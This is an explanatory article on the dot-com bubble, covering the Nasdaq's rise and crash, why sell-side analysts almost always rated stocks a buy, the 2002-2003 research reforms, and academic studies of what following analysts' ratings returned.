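# Dot-com era stock recommendations, market irrationality, and how to judge analysts who were wrong for years

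## The dot-com bubble and what a stock rating says

The dot-com bubble was a steep rise in the prices of American technology and internet shares that began around 1995 and peaked in March 2000, followed by a fall that lasted until October 2002. It is named after the ".com" in the web addresses of companies that did most of their business on the World Wide Web, which was then only a few years old. Many of these companies sold shares to the public before they had made any profit. In a bubble, prices are well above what expected future profits justify. Economists still dispute whether the dot-com years meet that definition.

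While prices were rising, analysts at brokerages and investment banks published advice on individual stocks and seldom advised anyone to sell. A few economists and officials warned that the market as a whole might be too expensive. For several years the analysts looked right and the warnings looked foolish. After March 2000 the positions reversed, and later still a handful of the companies the analysts had recommended grew into some of the most valuable in the world. How well either group did therefore depends a good deal on when one checks.

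### The price history

The bubble is usually measured by the Nasdaq Composite, an index of all the stocks that trade on the Nasdaq exchange, where almost all the new internet companies sold their shares. The index started at 100 in February 1971 and took more than twenty-four years to close above 1,000, on 17 July 1995, according to Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite*. It passed 3,000 on 3 November 1999 and 5,000 on 9 March 2000, and reached its highest close, 5,048.62, on 10 March. Some accounts, such as Fortune (2015), put the peak at 5,132, the highest level the index reached during a trading day.

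The year-end closes in Macrotrends' *NASDAQ Composite* give the shape of the whole episode.

| Year | Nasdaq at year's end | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 751.96 | −3.2% |
| 1995 | 1,052.13 | +39.9% |
| 1996 | 1,291.03 | +22.7% |
| 1997 | 1,570.35 | +21.6% |
| 1998 | 2,192.69 | +39.6% |
| 1999 | 4,069.31 | +85.6% |
| 2000 | 2,470.52 | −39.3% |
| 2001 | 1,950.40 | −21.1% |
| 2002 | 1,335.51 | −31.5% |

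From the end of 1994 to its peak, the index multiplied by 6.7, and about two thirds of the points it gained came after the end of 1998. It then fell for 31 months, to 1,114.11 on 9 October 2002, a loss of about 78%. An investor who has lost 78% needs a gain of roughly 350% to get back to the starting point, because the recovery starts from a much smaller sum.

The Nasdaq passed its dot-com peak on 23 April 2015, when it closed at 5,056.06, according to Reuters' *Nasdaq surpasses Internet-bubble peak to set new record* (2015). The Associated Press counted the wait as fifteen years, one month and thirteen days in *Nasdaq sets record high, 15 years after dot-com bubble* (2015). The S&P 500, a broader index of large American companies, had regained its dot-com peak in 2007.

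The Nasdaq's return to its old peak in 2015 overstates how well people who bought at the top had done. According to CBS News' *Nasdaq finally notches a new closing high*, the index would have had to reach about 6,900 to match that peak after inflation. The companies in the index had also changed. Apple, which had been close to failure in 2000, made up 9.7% of the index in 2015, and Google, which had no public shares in 2000, made up 2.4%. Failed companies drop out of an index and new ones come in, so its recovery is a poor guide to how any particular set of shares bought in March 2000 performed. The online pet shop Pets.com shut down that November, leaving its shareholders no chance of a recovery. Larger survivors also had lasting losses. Reuters reported that the technology stocks in the S&P 500 were still about 21% below their March 2000 level on the day the Nasdaq set its record.

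Walter Price, a technology fund manager, told the agency that in 2000 many fast-growing companies had sold at 200 or 300 times their next year's earnings. At 200 times earnings, a buyer pays $200 for each dollar of yearly profit, so if profits never grew, they would take 200 years to add up to the price. Such a price makes sense only to someone who expects profits to grow enormously for a long time, which a few companies did achieve.

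### Where "irrational exuberance" comes from

Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, used the phrase most often attached to these years, "irrational exuberance", in a dinner speech on 5 December 1996, before most of the rise in share prices. *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (Greenspan, 1996) is mostly about the history of American money and the Federal Reserve's independence. Greenspan turned to the stock market late in the speech, while discussing which prices a central bank should try to keep stable. The prices of goods and services plainly count, but he was less sure about the prices of shares and property, which are claims on future goods and services.

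He reasoned that low inflation makes the future less uncertain, which by itself is a sound reason for share prices to be higher. He then asked, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", but offered no method for telling. His example was Japan, where asset prices had undergone a long contraction. He argued that central bankers need not worry about a collapsing bubble if it leaves production, jobs and price stability unharmed. He noted that the crash of 1987 had done the economy little damage, but warned against complacency.

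Greenspan therefore never claimed that American shares were overpriced, and he didn't say at what level they would be or when they would fall. Investors took the question as a warning anyway. The Tokyo market, which was open as he spoke, closed about 3% down. *Irrational exuberance* (Abrams, 2026) cites a 1959 *Fortune* article in which Greenspan, then a 33-year-old adviser, already talked of "over-exuberance" and a possible speculative boom.

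Robert Shiller, an economist at Yale University, took the phrase "irrational exuberance" as the title of a book that came out in March 2000, the month the market peaked. Shiller later wrote that he had contributed the word "irrational" at a lunch with Greenspan before the speech, and that "exuberant" was Greenspan's own. His book describes a speculative bubble by how investors behave as it spreads. News of rising prices excites them, they pass on stories that seem to justify the rise, and the stories draw in more buyers, some of them out of envy. The definition at the head of this section instead compares prices with future profits, which nobody can observe at the time. Much of the later argument over whether there was a bubble comes from this difference.

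### Analysts and the people who pay them

Sell-side analysts work at brokerages or investment banks and publish research and ratings for their firms' clients. Most specialise in one industry. *Analyzing Analyst Recommendations*, an investor guide from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), also describes two other kinds of analyst. Buy-side analysts advise the mutual funds, hedge funds and other money managers that employ them, and their advice usually stays inside the firm. Independent analysts work for firms that do not sell new shares for companies, and their income often comes from subscriptions.

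Readers of sell-side research usually pay nothing for the reports. The firms that publish them earn money from the commissions clients pay when they trade, which a persuasive report can increase, and from investment banking. The most important part of investment banking here is underwriting, which means selling a company's new shares to investors for a fee. Underwriting can earn a firm more than its brokerage business or its research does. The firm's analyst may also be rating the company that chooses the underwriter, and that company's managers prefer favourable reports.

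### Ratings, price targets and the consensus

A rating is an analyst's published advice on a stock. The usual scale runs from 1 to 5, where 1 means strong buy, 2 buy, 3 hold, 4 sell and 5 strong sell. A falling average rating therefore means that analysts have become more favourable. Firms also use their own terms, such as "accumulate", "outperform" and "neutral", and the same word can mean different things at different firms.

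Researchers have to put different firms' ratings on a common scale before they can compare them. *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (2001), by Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, used more than 360,000 ratings that 269 brokerages issued between 1985 and 1996. The data company Zacks had collected the ratings and converted them to a five-point scale. More than half were buys, and fewer than 7% were sells.

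Many reports add a price target, the price the analyst expects the share to reach by some later date, often a year ahead. A target is easier to check than a rating because it is a number. "Buy" on its own might mean that the share will rise, or that it will rise more than the market or its competitors, and the period might be six months or five years. To score a rating, one needs to know its horizon, the period over which to judge it, and its benchmark, what the share is supposed to beat.

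*2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports*, a rule from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, now requires American firms to define their ratings in every report that uses them, including any time horizon and benchmark, and to disclose what share of their ratings are buys, holds and sells. A price target needs a reasonable basis and a clear explanation of the valuation method. Once a firm has had a rating or target on a stock for a year, its reports must also include a chart of the share price that marks every change in the rating or target, so readers can compare the advice with the stock's performance. The requirement to explain rating terms came from rule changes that the SEC approved in May 2002, more than two years after the market peaked.

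The consensus rating is the average of all current analysts' ratings on one stock. Suppose five analysts cover a company and rate it 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The consensus is 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8, a little better than a buy. If the analyst who gave the 3 stops covering the company, the other four average 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so the consensus improves although none of them changed a rating. In the study by Barber and colleagues, the most highly recommended group included every stock with a consensus of 1.5 or better, so this change would have moved the stock into that group.

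The number of analysts matters too. An average rating close to 1 is much easier to reach with two analysts than with ten, because nearly all of them must give the top rating. Stocks in the study's top group were mostly smaller companies and had 2.35 analysts each on average, compared with 4.93 in the middle group, so a very favorable consensus can be the opinion of only two people.

### Measuring a rating against the market

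In a year when nearly all stocks rise, nearly every "buy" rating makes money, so the profit is very weak evidence of the analyst's skill. The standard correction is to use the market-adjusted return, which is the stock's return minus the market's return over the same period.

- A stock rises 30% while the market rises 40%: 30 − 40 = −10 percentage points.
- A stock falls 20% while the market falls 35%: −20 − (−35) = +15 percentage points.

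The first "buy" was a poor pick even though investors who followed it made money, and the second was a good pick, at least for people who meant to own shares anyway, even though it lost money.

In the dot-com years, the choice of which market return to subtract could reverse the verdict on a recommendation. In 1999 the S&P 500 rose 19.5% and the Nasdaq 85.6%, so a technology stock that gained 50% beat the S&P 500 by about 30 points and trailed the Nasdaq by about 36. Barber and colleagues subtracted the return of a single index that covered the three main American exchanges and gave large companies more weight than small ones. Subtracting the market's return also removes the movement of the market as a whole, which is what the public warnings were about. An analyst can pick the best stocks in a market that halves, earn an excellent market-adjusted record and leave clients with heavy losses.

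### Two ways of being wrong for years

An analyst can recommend stocks that then lose money for years. A client who invested $10,000 on 10 March 2000 in shares that moved with the Nasdaq would have had about $2,200 left by October 2002 and would not have recovered the $10,000 until 2015.

A forecaster can also warn of a fall that does not come for years. Suppose someone gave that warning at the end of 1996, with the Nasdaq at 1,291. Clients who sold their shares would have missed a rise of 291% over the next thirty-eight months. Clients who also made a short sale, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, would have lost money. The SEC's *An Introduction to Short Sales* gives the example of an investor who borrows a share and sells it at $60. The investor gains $20 if the price drops to $40 and loses $20 if it climbs to $80. Because the price can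 rise without limit, so can the loss. A $10,000 short sale at the end of 1996, in shares that tracked the Nasdaq, would have shown a loss of about $29,000 at the peak.

By October 2002 the index stood 14% below its level at the end of 1996, and the warning of that winter no longer looked silly. Someone who ignored it and bought at the end of 1996 had more than tripled their money by the end of 1999, but was up only 3.4% by the end of 2002. The analyst's error is easier to see than a warning that comes too early, because it leaves losses on an account statement. People who act on an early warning mostly miss gains, and their statements show no loss from it unless they also sold short.

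## Why almost every rating was a buy

First Call, which collected brokers' research and sold it to professional investors, counted the ratings on the stocks it tracked in 1999. Buys made up 66%, sells 0.8%, and holds nearly all the rest.

The share of buy ratings rose from 1996 until 2000 and then fell steadily through mid-2003, according to *Buys, holds, and sells* (2006) by Barber, Trueman and colleagues, whose 2001 study had ranked stocks by consensus rating. The research covered 438,000 ratings from 463 brokerages and investment banks on more than 12,000 companies, according to the University of Michigan's summary, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004), which also gives these figures.

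| Date | Buys | Sells | Buys for each sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 2000 | 74% | 2% | 37 |
| Mid-2002 | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% | 3.2 |
| June 2003 | 42% | 17% | 2.5 |

Estimates of the share of ratings that were sells around 2000 range from under 1% to about 2%, depending on what the source counted. Databases cover different sets of brokers, and First Call got most of its material from the large ones. One count may treat terms such as "reduce" and "underperform" as sells, while another treats them as holds. A count of the ratings in force on one day misses a sell that lapsed when the analyst stopped covering the company, while a count of every rating issued in a year includes it. Because there were so few sells, small differences in classification greatly change the ratio of buys to sells, which was 83 to 1 in First Call's 1999 figures.

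### Underwriting fees

A company planning an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, chooses a bank to lead the sale. In surveys from the 1990s, about three quarters of the executives making that choice said the bank's research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors. Analysts who helped win such business could earn bonuses two to four times those of colleagues who did not. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* printed a Morgan Stanley memo that set out the aim that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

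In 1999 Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, tested whether this affected the quality of the advice. They took 391 companies that went public in 1990 and 1991 and collected their First Call ratings over the following year. They found 112 buys from affiliated analysts (those at the bank that had led the IPO) and 102 from analysts at other firms. They subtracted the return on companies of similar size from each stock's return.

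| Period | Buys from the lead underwriter | Buys from other firms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the rating | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| Year after the rating | −5.3% | +13.1% |

Affiliated analysts tended to say "buy" after a share had slipped, which looks like an attempt to prop it up. Investors seem to have trusted those buys a little less at first, though the gap in three-day returns is small enough to be chance. They didn't discount them nearly enough, because over the next year those buys did about 18 percentage points worse than buys from unaffiliated analysts. An underwriter examines a company's affairs before selling its shares, so its analysts might have known more than others, but then their buys should have done better.

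Poor stock-picking by the banks doesn't explain the gap either. For 12 of the 14 main underwriters, buy ratings on other banks' IPOs did better than buy ratings on their own. But an honest mistake could produce the same pattern, because the bank that wins a deal is often the one with the highest opinion of the company, and its analyst may go on sincerely overrating it. Michaely and Womack admitted that their data could not separate this "winner's curse" from deliberate favouritism, so they put the two explanations to 26 finance professionals. All 13 investment managers blamed the conflict of interest, as did 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they went against their own trade. Still, the poll recorded only opinions, which press coverage may have influenced.

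Underwriting ties can't account for most of the tilt toward buy ratings, because most ratings came from analysts without such ties, and those ratings were tilted too. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) examined 121,130 ratings from late 1993 to 2002. They defined affiliation broadly, including later share sales, co-underwriters and bond issues, yet only about 9% of the ratings came from affiliated analysts. On a scale where 1 is a strong buy and 3 a hold, affiliated analysts averaged about 2.0, roughly a quarter of a point more favorable than the 2.24 average for unaffiliated analysts. Brokerages that underwrote nothing between 1987 and 2002 averaged about 2.3, still well on the buy side of a hold.

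Part of the pressure to give high ratings came from business a bank hoped to win. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) included pressure from potential clients as well as current ones, and measured each firm's conflicts by the shares of its revenue that came from investment banking and from brokerage. Analysts at firms with larger conflicts gave higher ratings, and the effect of banking was strongest in the late 1990s. Banking conflicts don't explain the ratings at firms with no banking business.

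### Access, commissions and careers

Analysts need company managers to take their calls. Some managers complained to analysts whose ratings they thought too low, and some stopped talking to them. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs of this pressure in earnings forecasts. Some analysts started out optimistic about a company's profits and turned pessimistic just before it reported, which let managers beat the forecast. These analysts made more accurate forecasts than others and were less likely to lose their jobs. The pattern was stronger at companies whose earnings were hard to predict, where a manager's help is most useful. It held whether or not the analyst's firm did investment banking, so the need for access could also bias ratings from independent brokers.

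Commissions also encouraged buy ratings. Any investor with money can act on a buy, but few will sell short, so a sell mostly interests people who already own the stock. Large clients who owned a stock could press the analyst to keep its rating up, since a downgrade would reduce the value of their holding.

Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, traced the jobs and earnings forecasts of roughly 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerages between 1983 and 2000. They had no pay data, so they counted a move to a more prestigious firm as a reward and a move to a less prestigious one as a punishment. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move up, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move down. But among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to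 move up and 38% less likely to move down. Accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, to the careers of analysts covering companies that their own firm had underwritten.

Accuracy also mattered less to analysts' careers in 1996 to 2000 than in the preceding ten years, and optimism seems to have mattered more, though the evidence for that is somewhat weaker. Brokerages therefore became more forgiving of wrong profit forecasts just when stock prices were furthest out of line with profits. However, Hong and Kubik measured earnings forecasts, not ratings, and optimistic forecasters may also have been better at selling, which would earn promotion on its own. Their results therefore don't show that anyone changed a rating to get ahead.

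### Honest reasons for a buy

Sell ratings may have been rare partly because analysts chose not to cover companies they disliked. Suppose an analyst follows 20 companies, likes 12, is lukewarm about three and dislikes five. Rating all of them honestly gives 60% buys, 15% holds and 25% sells. If the analyst drops the five disliked companies, the published ratings are 80% buys, 20% holds and no sells, even though every rating is sincere.

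Maureen McNichols and Patricia O'Brien made this case in *Self-Selection and Analyst Coverage* (1997), which found that analysts gave better ratings to stocks they had newly taken up than to those they already covered, and that the stocks they dropped had tended to carry worse ratings beforehand. Dropping a company also avoids a quarrel with its managers, so it is hard to separate honest selection from fear of offending them. Selection best explains the ratings of smaller companies. Brokerages could hardly avoid covering the largest ones, yet analysts seldom rated those "sell" either.

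Analysts may also have shared the general optimism about stocks. An analyst who sincerely expected profits to grow as fast as the market implied would rate most stocks a buy. Sincere belief can't explain every buy rating, though. In some cases, such as Henry Blodget's e-mails at Merrill Lynch, private messages show that the analyst thought much less of a stock than the published rating suggested.

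A more general test compares analysts' ratings with their own profit forecasts. If analysts say "buy" when a share looks cheap against the profits they expect, stocks that look cheap on their forecasts should have the better ratings. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Congress's auditor, describes a study by Ran Barniv and colleagues which found that, before 2000, the stocks analysts rated most highly were on average worse value on the analysts' own forecasts. Higher ratings went with better value only after the reforms of 2002 and 2003. This is evidence against the idea that ratings simply followed honest valuations, but it isn't conclusive, because the researchers had to assume which valuation formula the analysts used. Analysts who gave more weight to growth a decade ahead might have ranked the stocks quite differently.

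### Reading a hold as a sell

Professional investors knew that sells were rare and adjusted for it. In Kiplinger's *Decoding Wall Street's Ratings*, Stephen McClellan, a former analyst, explained that a cut from buy to hold meant "a very strong sell", and that a rise from sell to neutral meant a strong buy. Share prices moved accordingly. In the IPO sample of 1990 and 1991, prices rose by an average of 3.5% over three days after a new buy and fell by 12.7% after removal from a buy list. They fell by 10.5% after the three outright sells, though three cases are too few to compare.

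Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether small investors also understood the code. They matched ratings from February 1994 to July 2001 with records of New York Stock Exchange trades, treating trades under $20,000 as the work of individuals and trades over $50,000 as the work of institutions. They judged that the buyer was in a hurry if the price was closer to what sellers were asking, and that the seller was if it was closer to what buyers were offering. An unusual surplus of hurried buyers after a rating meant that people were acting on it. The results for unaffiliated analysts' ratings follow.

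| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders behaved as if every rating was about one step too high, while small traders took ratings at face value. When the analyst's firm had underwritten the company, large traders discounted its buys and strong buys further, but small traders reacted as they did to any other buy.

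One defence of the small traders is that finding out who had underwritten what took effort. That might explain why they ignored affiliation, but not their response to holds, since anyone who saw a few dozen ratings could notice that almost none were sells. Small traders also gave no special credit to ratings from brokerages with no underwriting business, though those brokerages were easy to identify. The weak point of the study is its use of trade size to tell institutions from individuals, because a fund can split a large order into small ones. The study checked this measure against quarterly records of share ownership. Institutional ownership rose with hurried buying in large trades and fell with hurried buying in small trades, as it should if the sorting was roughly right.

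Investors who took the ratings literally probably lost money to those who didn't. GAO cites a study by Gus De Franco, Hai Lu and Florin Vasvari that found signs of a transfer of wealth from individuals to institutions during periods when banks later punished by regulators had allegedly issued misleading ratings. Other economists doubt that the harm was large. Erik Sirri noted that the regulators never showed a clear link between the conflicts and investors' losses, and Agrawal and Chen concluded from price and volume reactions that the market as a whole discounted conflicted analysts properly. Both views can be partly right, because if institutions set the price, a biased rating may not inflate it much, but an individual who buys on that rating still ends up with a poor stock.

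### What a broker's other ratings reveal

A broker's mix of ratings can help investors interpret them. Suppose two equally skilled brokers each rank the same 100 stocks from worst (1) to best (100), and one rates the top 74 as buys while the other rates only the top 42 as buys. The first broker's buys have an average rank of 63.5, not far above the middle, while the second broker's have an average rank of 79.5. But a hold or sell is a worse sign from the first broker, whose 26 holds and sells have an average rank of 13.5, compared with 29.5 for the second broker's 58.

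In real ratings, a broker's advice was worth more when the broker rarely gave it. According to the University of Michigan, buy ratings from the brokers with the smallest share of buys beat those from the brokers with the largest share by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month, or about six points a year. For downgrades to hold or sell, the brokers with the largest share of buys gave the better advice, by 0.46 points a month.

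UC Davis' *Independents Outperformed Banks on Stock Advice, Study Says* reports that from 1996 to mid-2003, buys from firms without investment banking did about 8 points a year better than buys from investment banks. The banks' holds and sells did about 4 points a year better than the independents'. Conflicts of interest would produce this second result too, because a bank that is reluctant to downgrade a company will do it only when the news is very bad.

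### The rules of 2002 and 2003

Regulators began examining analysts' conflicts in 1999. In April 2002 the New York attorney general's office announced its case against Merrill Lynch, with evidence that analysts had faced pressure to please banking clients. A joint investigation of other firms followed. On 10 May 2002 the SEC approved new rules for the brokerage industry (SEC, *NASD and NYSE Rulemaking*, 2002). The best known is Rule 2711 of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulator that later became part of FINRA.

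Rule 2711 first required firms to publish the distribution of their ratings. It also barred investment bankers from supervising analysts or approving their reports, and barred firms from promising favourable research to win business or tying analysts' pay to particular banking deals. Amendments in 2003 stopped analysts from joining sales pitches to prospective clients and banned firms from retaliating against analysts who criticised those clients.

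The Global Research Analyst Settlement went further, but it bound only the firms that signed it. Ten large firms, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, agreed to it in April 2003, and two more settled on similar terms in 2004. The payments totaled more than $1.4 billion and covered penalties, repayments meant for harmed investors, investor education and independent research for customers. Each firm had to house analysts and bankers separately, set analysts' pay without regard to banking revenue, keep bankers out of decisions about which companies to cover, and limit contact between the two departments with a firewall.

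Critics thought the settlement terms were mild. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?* reported that the firms admitted no guilt and that regulators fined and disciplined only two analysts. Columbia law professor John Coffee called the result an "uneasy compromise". Analysts' pay could still depend on the whole firm's profits, which included banking fees, and analysts and bankers could still meet outside the office.

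### How far the rules moved the ratings

Share prices were falling over the same period, and analysts become gloomier when prices fall. But falling prices alone would not produce the timing of the changes, which suggests that the rules mattered too. The share of buy ratings fell by 14 points between the 2000 peak and mid-2002, a period that covered most of the crash. It fell by another 15 points in the next six months, when the disclosure rule took effect, and sell ratings almost tripled. The market reached its low in October 2002, but buy ratings had slipped a little further by June 2003, even though prices were recovering.

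The rule wasn't the only cause of the change either. Its first months coincided with the Merrill Lynch case, a new federal law on corporate fraud and a wider investigation that every large bank knew about. Affiliated analysts had issued hardly any sell ratings before 2002. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that 22 of the sells affiliated analysts issued that year came from Morgan Stanley, as the firm tried to repair its analysts' reputation.

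Some of the change was also relabelling. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, 2009) found that many brokerages replaced their five-step rating scales with three-step ones after the reforms. A firm that moves from "strong buy, buy, hold, sell, strong sell" to "overweight, equal weight, underweight" has to rate every stock again, and some old buys become "equal weight" even though the firm's opinion of the company hasn't fallen.

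The ten firms that settled in 2003 had been no more skewed toward buy ratings than the rest of the industry at the peak, but they cut their buys more sharply after Rule 2711. Of the ten studies of the reforms that GAO reviewed, six examined whether ratings became less optimistic, and five of those found that they did. The sixth found the opposite but did not adjust for differences between analysts. Before the reforms, analysts at firms that had recently underwritten a company were more likely than others to rate it a buy. That difference largely disappeared afterwards, but these analysts remained less willing to rate the company a hold or a sell.

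It is much less clear whether the advice improved. Three studies in the review tested whether ratings became more profitable to follow, and only one found that they did. Three of the four studies that looked at rating changes found that investors learned no more from them than before, or learned less. One money manager told GAO's staff that research had become more independent but not necessarily better. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study, made twenty years after the settlement, that found recommendations had improved for institutional clients but not for ordinary investors.

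The settlement's special restrictions have now largely ended. On 5 December 2025, the SEC agreed to end the remaining ones, partly because FINRA's Rule 2241 has covered the same conflicts across the industry since 2015, according to the SEC's *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025). They included the firewall between analysts and bankers, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). On 16 December, a federal judge in New York granted Merrill Lynch's request to end them, a court record at NYU shows.

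Sells have become scarce again. In 2025 the data company FactSet counted roughly 55% buys, 40% holds and 5% sells among ratings of S&P 500 companies, or about 11 buys for each sell. These are large, successful companies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable with the 2003 count, which covered thousands of stocks of every size. Even so, sells were rare at firms that had been under rules against bankers' influence for two decades. Those rules did little about managers who withhold access, clients who don't want their holdings downgraded, or analysts who prefer to write about companies they like.

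## What following the ratings returned

Ratings that lean heavily towards "buy" can still be worth following if the stocks analysts rate highest go on to do better than those they rate lowest. To test this, researchers calculate what an investor who followed the ratings would have earned, then subtract what the same investor could have earned from similar stocks without using the ratings.

### Turning ratings into portfolios

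In a 2001 study, Barber and colleagues measured the returns from following analysts' ratings from 1986 to 1996. At the close of every trading day, they averaged the current ratings on each covered stock and sorted the stocks into five portfolios, from a consensus of 1.5 or better at the top to a consensus worse than 3 at the bottom. Larger companies had more weight in each portfolio. They recorded each portfolio's return the next day, then sorted the stocks again to reflect any changes in the ratings.

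Take three stocks on a Monday evening, and suppose the market as a whole rises 0.5% on Tuesday.

| Stock | Market value | Ratings | Consensus | Group | Tuesday's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 billion | 1, 1, 2 | 1.33 | Top | +2% |
| B | $2 billion | 1, 2 | 1.5 | Top | −2% |
| C | $5 billion | 3, 4 | 3.5 | Bottom | −0.5% |

A is worth three times as much as B, so it gets three quarters of the money in the top portfolio. That portfolio returns 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × (−2%) = 1%, which is 0.5 percentage points more than the market. The bottom portfolio holds only C and returns 1 percentage point less than the market.

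Suppose one of B's analysts cuts the rating from 1 to 3 during Tuesday. B's consensus moves from 1.5 to 2.5, which puts it in the middle group, so the investor sells it at Tuesday's close. By then the top portfolio has already taken the loss from B's 2% fall, much of which the cut may have caused. B makes up about 24% of the portfolio at that point, so the day's turnover, the share of the portfolio sold, is about 24%.

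With upgrades too, the investor buys at the close, after the price has jumped. Over the three days around a rating change, stocks beat the market by about 1.5% when an analyst went from hold to strong buy, and trailed it by about 2.2% when an analyst went from strong buy to hold. Someone who heard the news before the public could have earned more than the study's portfolios did.

Weighting by market value also avoids a false profit. A stock's closing price may be a buyer's bid one day and a seller's slightly higher asking price the next. An investor who reset every holding to the same size each day would seem to profit by buying at the bid and selling at the asking price, but nobody could collect that gain in practice.

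### Allowing for the kind of stock

Subtracting the market's return isn't enough if analysts prefer a certain kind of stock. Small companies sometimes beat large ones for years on end, and an analyst who recommended nothing but small companies would look skilled for as long as that lasted. The study therefore estimated this equation from each portfolio's monthly returns:

Rp − Rf = α + β(Rm − Rf) + s·SMB + h·HML + m·MOM + ε

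Rp is the portfolio's return for the month, Rf the return on one-month Treasury bills and Rm the return on the market. SMB ("small minus big") is how much small companies beat large ones that month. HML ("high minus low") is how much value stocks (those with low prices relative to book value) beat growth stocks (those with high prices relative to book value). MOM is how much the previous year's winners beat its losers. The coefficients β, s, h and m measure how strongly the portfolio moves with the market, SMB, HML and MOM, and ε is the month's random noise. The abnormal return, α, is the average monthly gain that the portfolio's mix of stocks doesn't account for.

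For the top-rated portfolio the estimates were β = 1.06, s = 0.21, h = −0.31 and m = 0.01, which means it tilted toward small growth stocks and was slightly riskier than the market. In a month when the market beats Treasury bills by 1 point, small companies beat large ones by 2, growth stocks beat value stocks by 2 and MOM is zero, a portfolio with those coefficients should beat bills by 1.06 + 0.42 + 0.62 = 2.1 points. If it beats them by 2.5, the abnormal return is 0.4 points, even though the portfolio finished 1.5 points ahead of the market. In a month when value beats growth by 5 points, the growth tilt takes about 1.6 points off the portfolio's return.

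### Eleven good years, before costs

From 1986 to 1996 the portfolios lined up in the order the ratings implied.

| Consensus rating | Average number of stocks | Return per month | Market-adjusted, per month | Abnormal return, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 760 | 1.58% | +0.35% | +4.1% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 810 | 1.50% | +0.27% | +2.5% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 646 | 1.26% | +0.04% | −0.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 804 | 1.12% | −0.10% | −1.3% |
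| Worse than 3 | 211 | 0.56% | −0.67% | −4.9% |

The top group returned a compounded 18.8% a year, compared with 14.5% for the market and 5.8% for the bottom group. The abnormal returns of the top and bottom groups were too large to put down to chance, but those of the two groups just below the middle of the scale were not. Analysts' picks therefore contained information, mostly at the two ends of the scale.

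Stocks that no analyst in the database covered also did badly, with an abnormal return of about −3% a year. That fits McNichols and O'Brien's finding that analysts tend to drop companies they expect to do poorly. A lack of coverage was a mildly bad sign, much as a hold rating was.

Analysts' ratings were most useful for smaller companies. Among the few hundred largest, Barber and colleagues found no reliable difference between the returns of the best-rated and worst-rated stocks. So an investor who bought only large, well-known companies had little reason to expect ratings to help. These were also the companies that the most famous analysts covered.

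They also split the sample into months when the market rose and months when it fell, and the top-rated group beat the bottom-rated one in both. But the falling months were scattered through a long rise in share prices, so the test couldn't show how the ratings would do when the kind of company analysts favoured fell out of fashion for two years.

### What delay and trading cost

These returns are for a hypothetical investor who checked the consensus on thousands of stocks every evening. An investor who updated the portfolio only weekly or monthly would have earned an abnormal return of 2 to 2.5% a year on the top group, and most of those figures aren't reliably above zero. One who traded every day but always reacted a month late would have gained less than 1%. Prices adjusted to good news within weeks. Stocks that had joined the top group within the past five trading days beat the market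 by 1.4% a month, compared with 0.3% for those that had been there for more than 21 days.

Prices adjusted more slowly to unfavourable ratings than to favourable ones. The lowest-rated stocks still had an abnormal return of about −2.5% a year for an investor who reacted a month late. Such an investor could therefore get more use from analysts' unfavourable ratings than from their favourable ones, although brokers advertised the favourable ones.

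Trading costs erased the gain. The average covered stock changed rating group 3.8 times a year, so the top portfolio had an annual turnover of 458%, meaning the investor replaced the whole portfolio about four and a half times. Barber and colleagues estimated that selling one stock and buying another cost 1.31% of the money involved, including commissions, the gap between buying and selling prices, and the effect of the investor's own trades on the price. Annual trading costs were therefore 4.58 × 1.31% = 6.0%, which turned a gain of 4.1% into a loss of 1.9%. Updating the portfolio once a month cut turnover to 274%, but the 3.6% cost still exceeded the smaller gain. Limiting the portfolio to the smallest companies, where the ratings worked best, didn't help, because each round of trading there cost about 4.1%.

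Ratings were more useful to people who were going to trade anyway. A saver choosing between two otherwise similar stocks paid the same trading costs for either, and did better on average with the one analysts preferred.

### The results for 2000 and 2001

*Reassessing the Returns to Analysts' Stock Recommendations* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2003) found that from 1996 to 1999 the most and least favoured stocks earned market-adjusted returns similar to those of earlier years. InformIT's *Picking Stocks*, a popular account of an earlier version of that research, reports that the top group beat the market by only about 2% a year in that period, down from more than 4%. After 1999 the least favoured stocks did better than the most favoured. *Prophets and Losses* (Barber, Lehavy and colleagues, 2001), a working paper covering only 2000, gave the first estimate of the size of this reversal.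 The figures below are all market-adjusted but not adjusted for size, value or momentum.

| Period | Most favoured stocks, per year | Least favoured stocks, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1996 | +3.97% | −9.06% |
| 2000, in the 2001 working paper | −31.20% | +48.66% |
| 2000, in the 2003 article | about −7% | +17.6% |
| 2001, in the 2003 article | about −7% | +9.3% |
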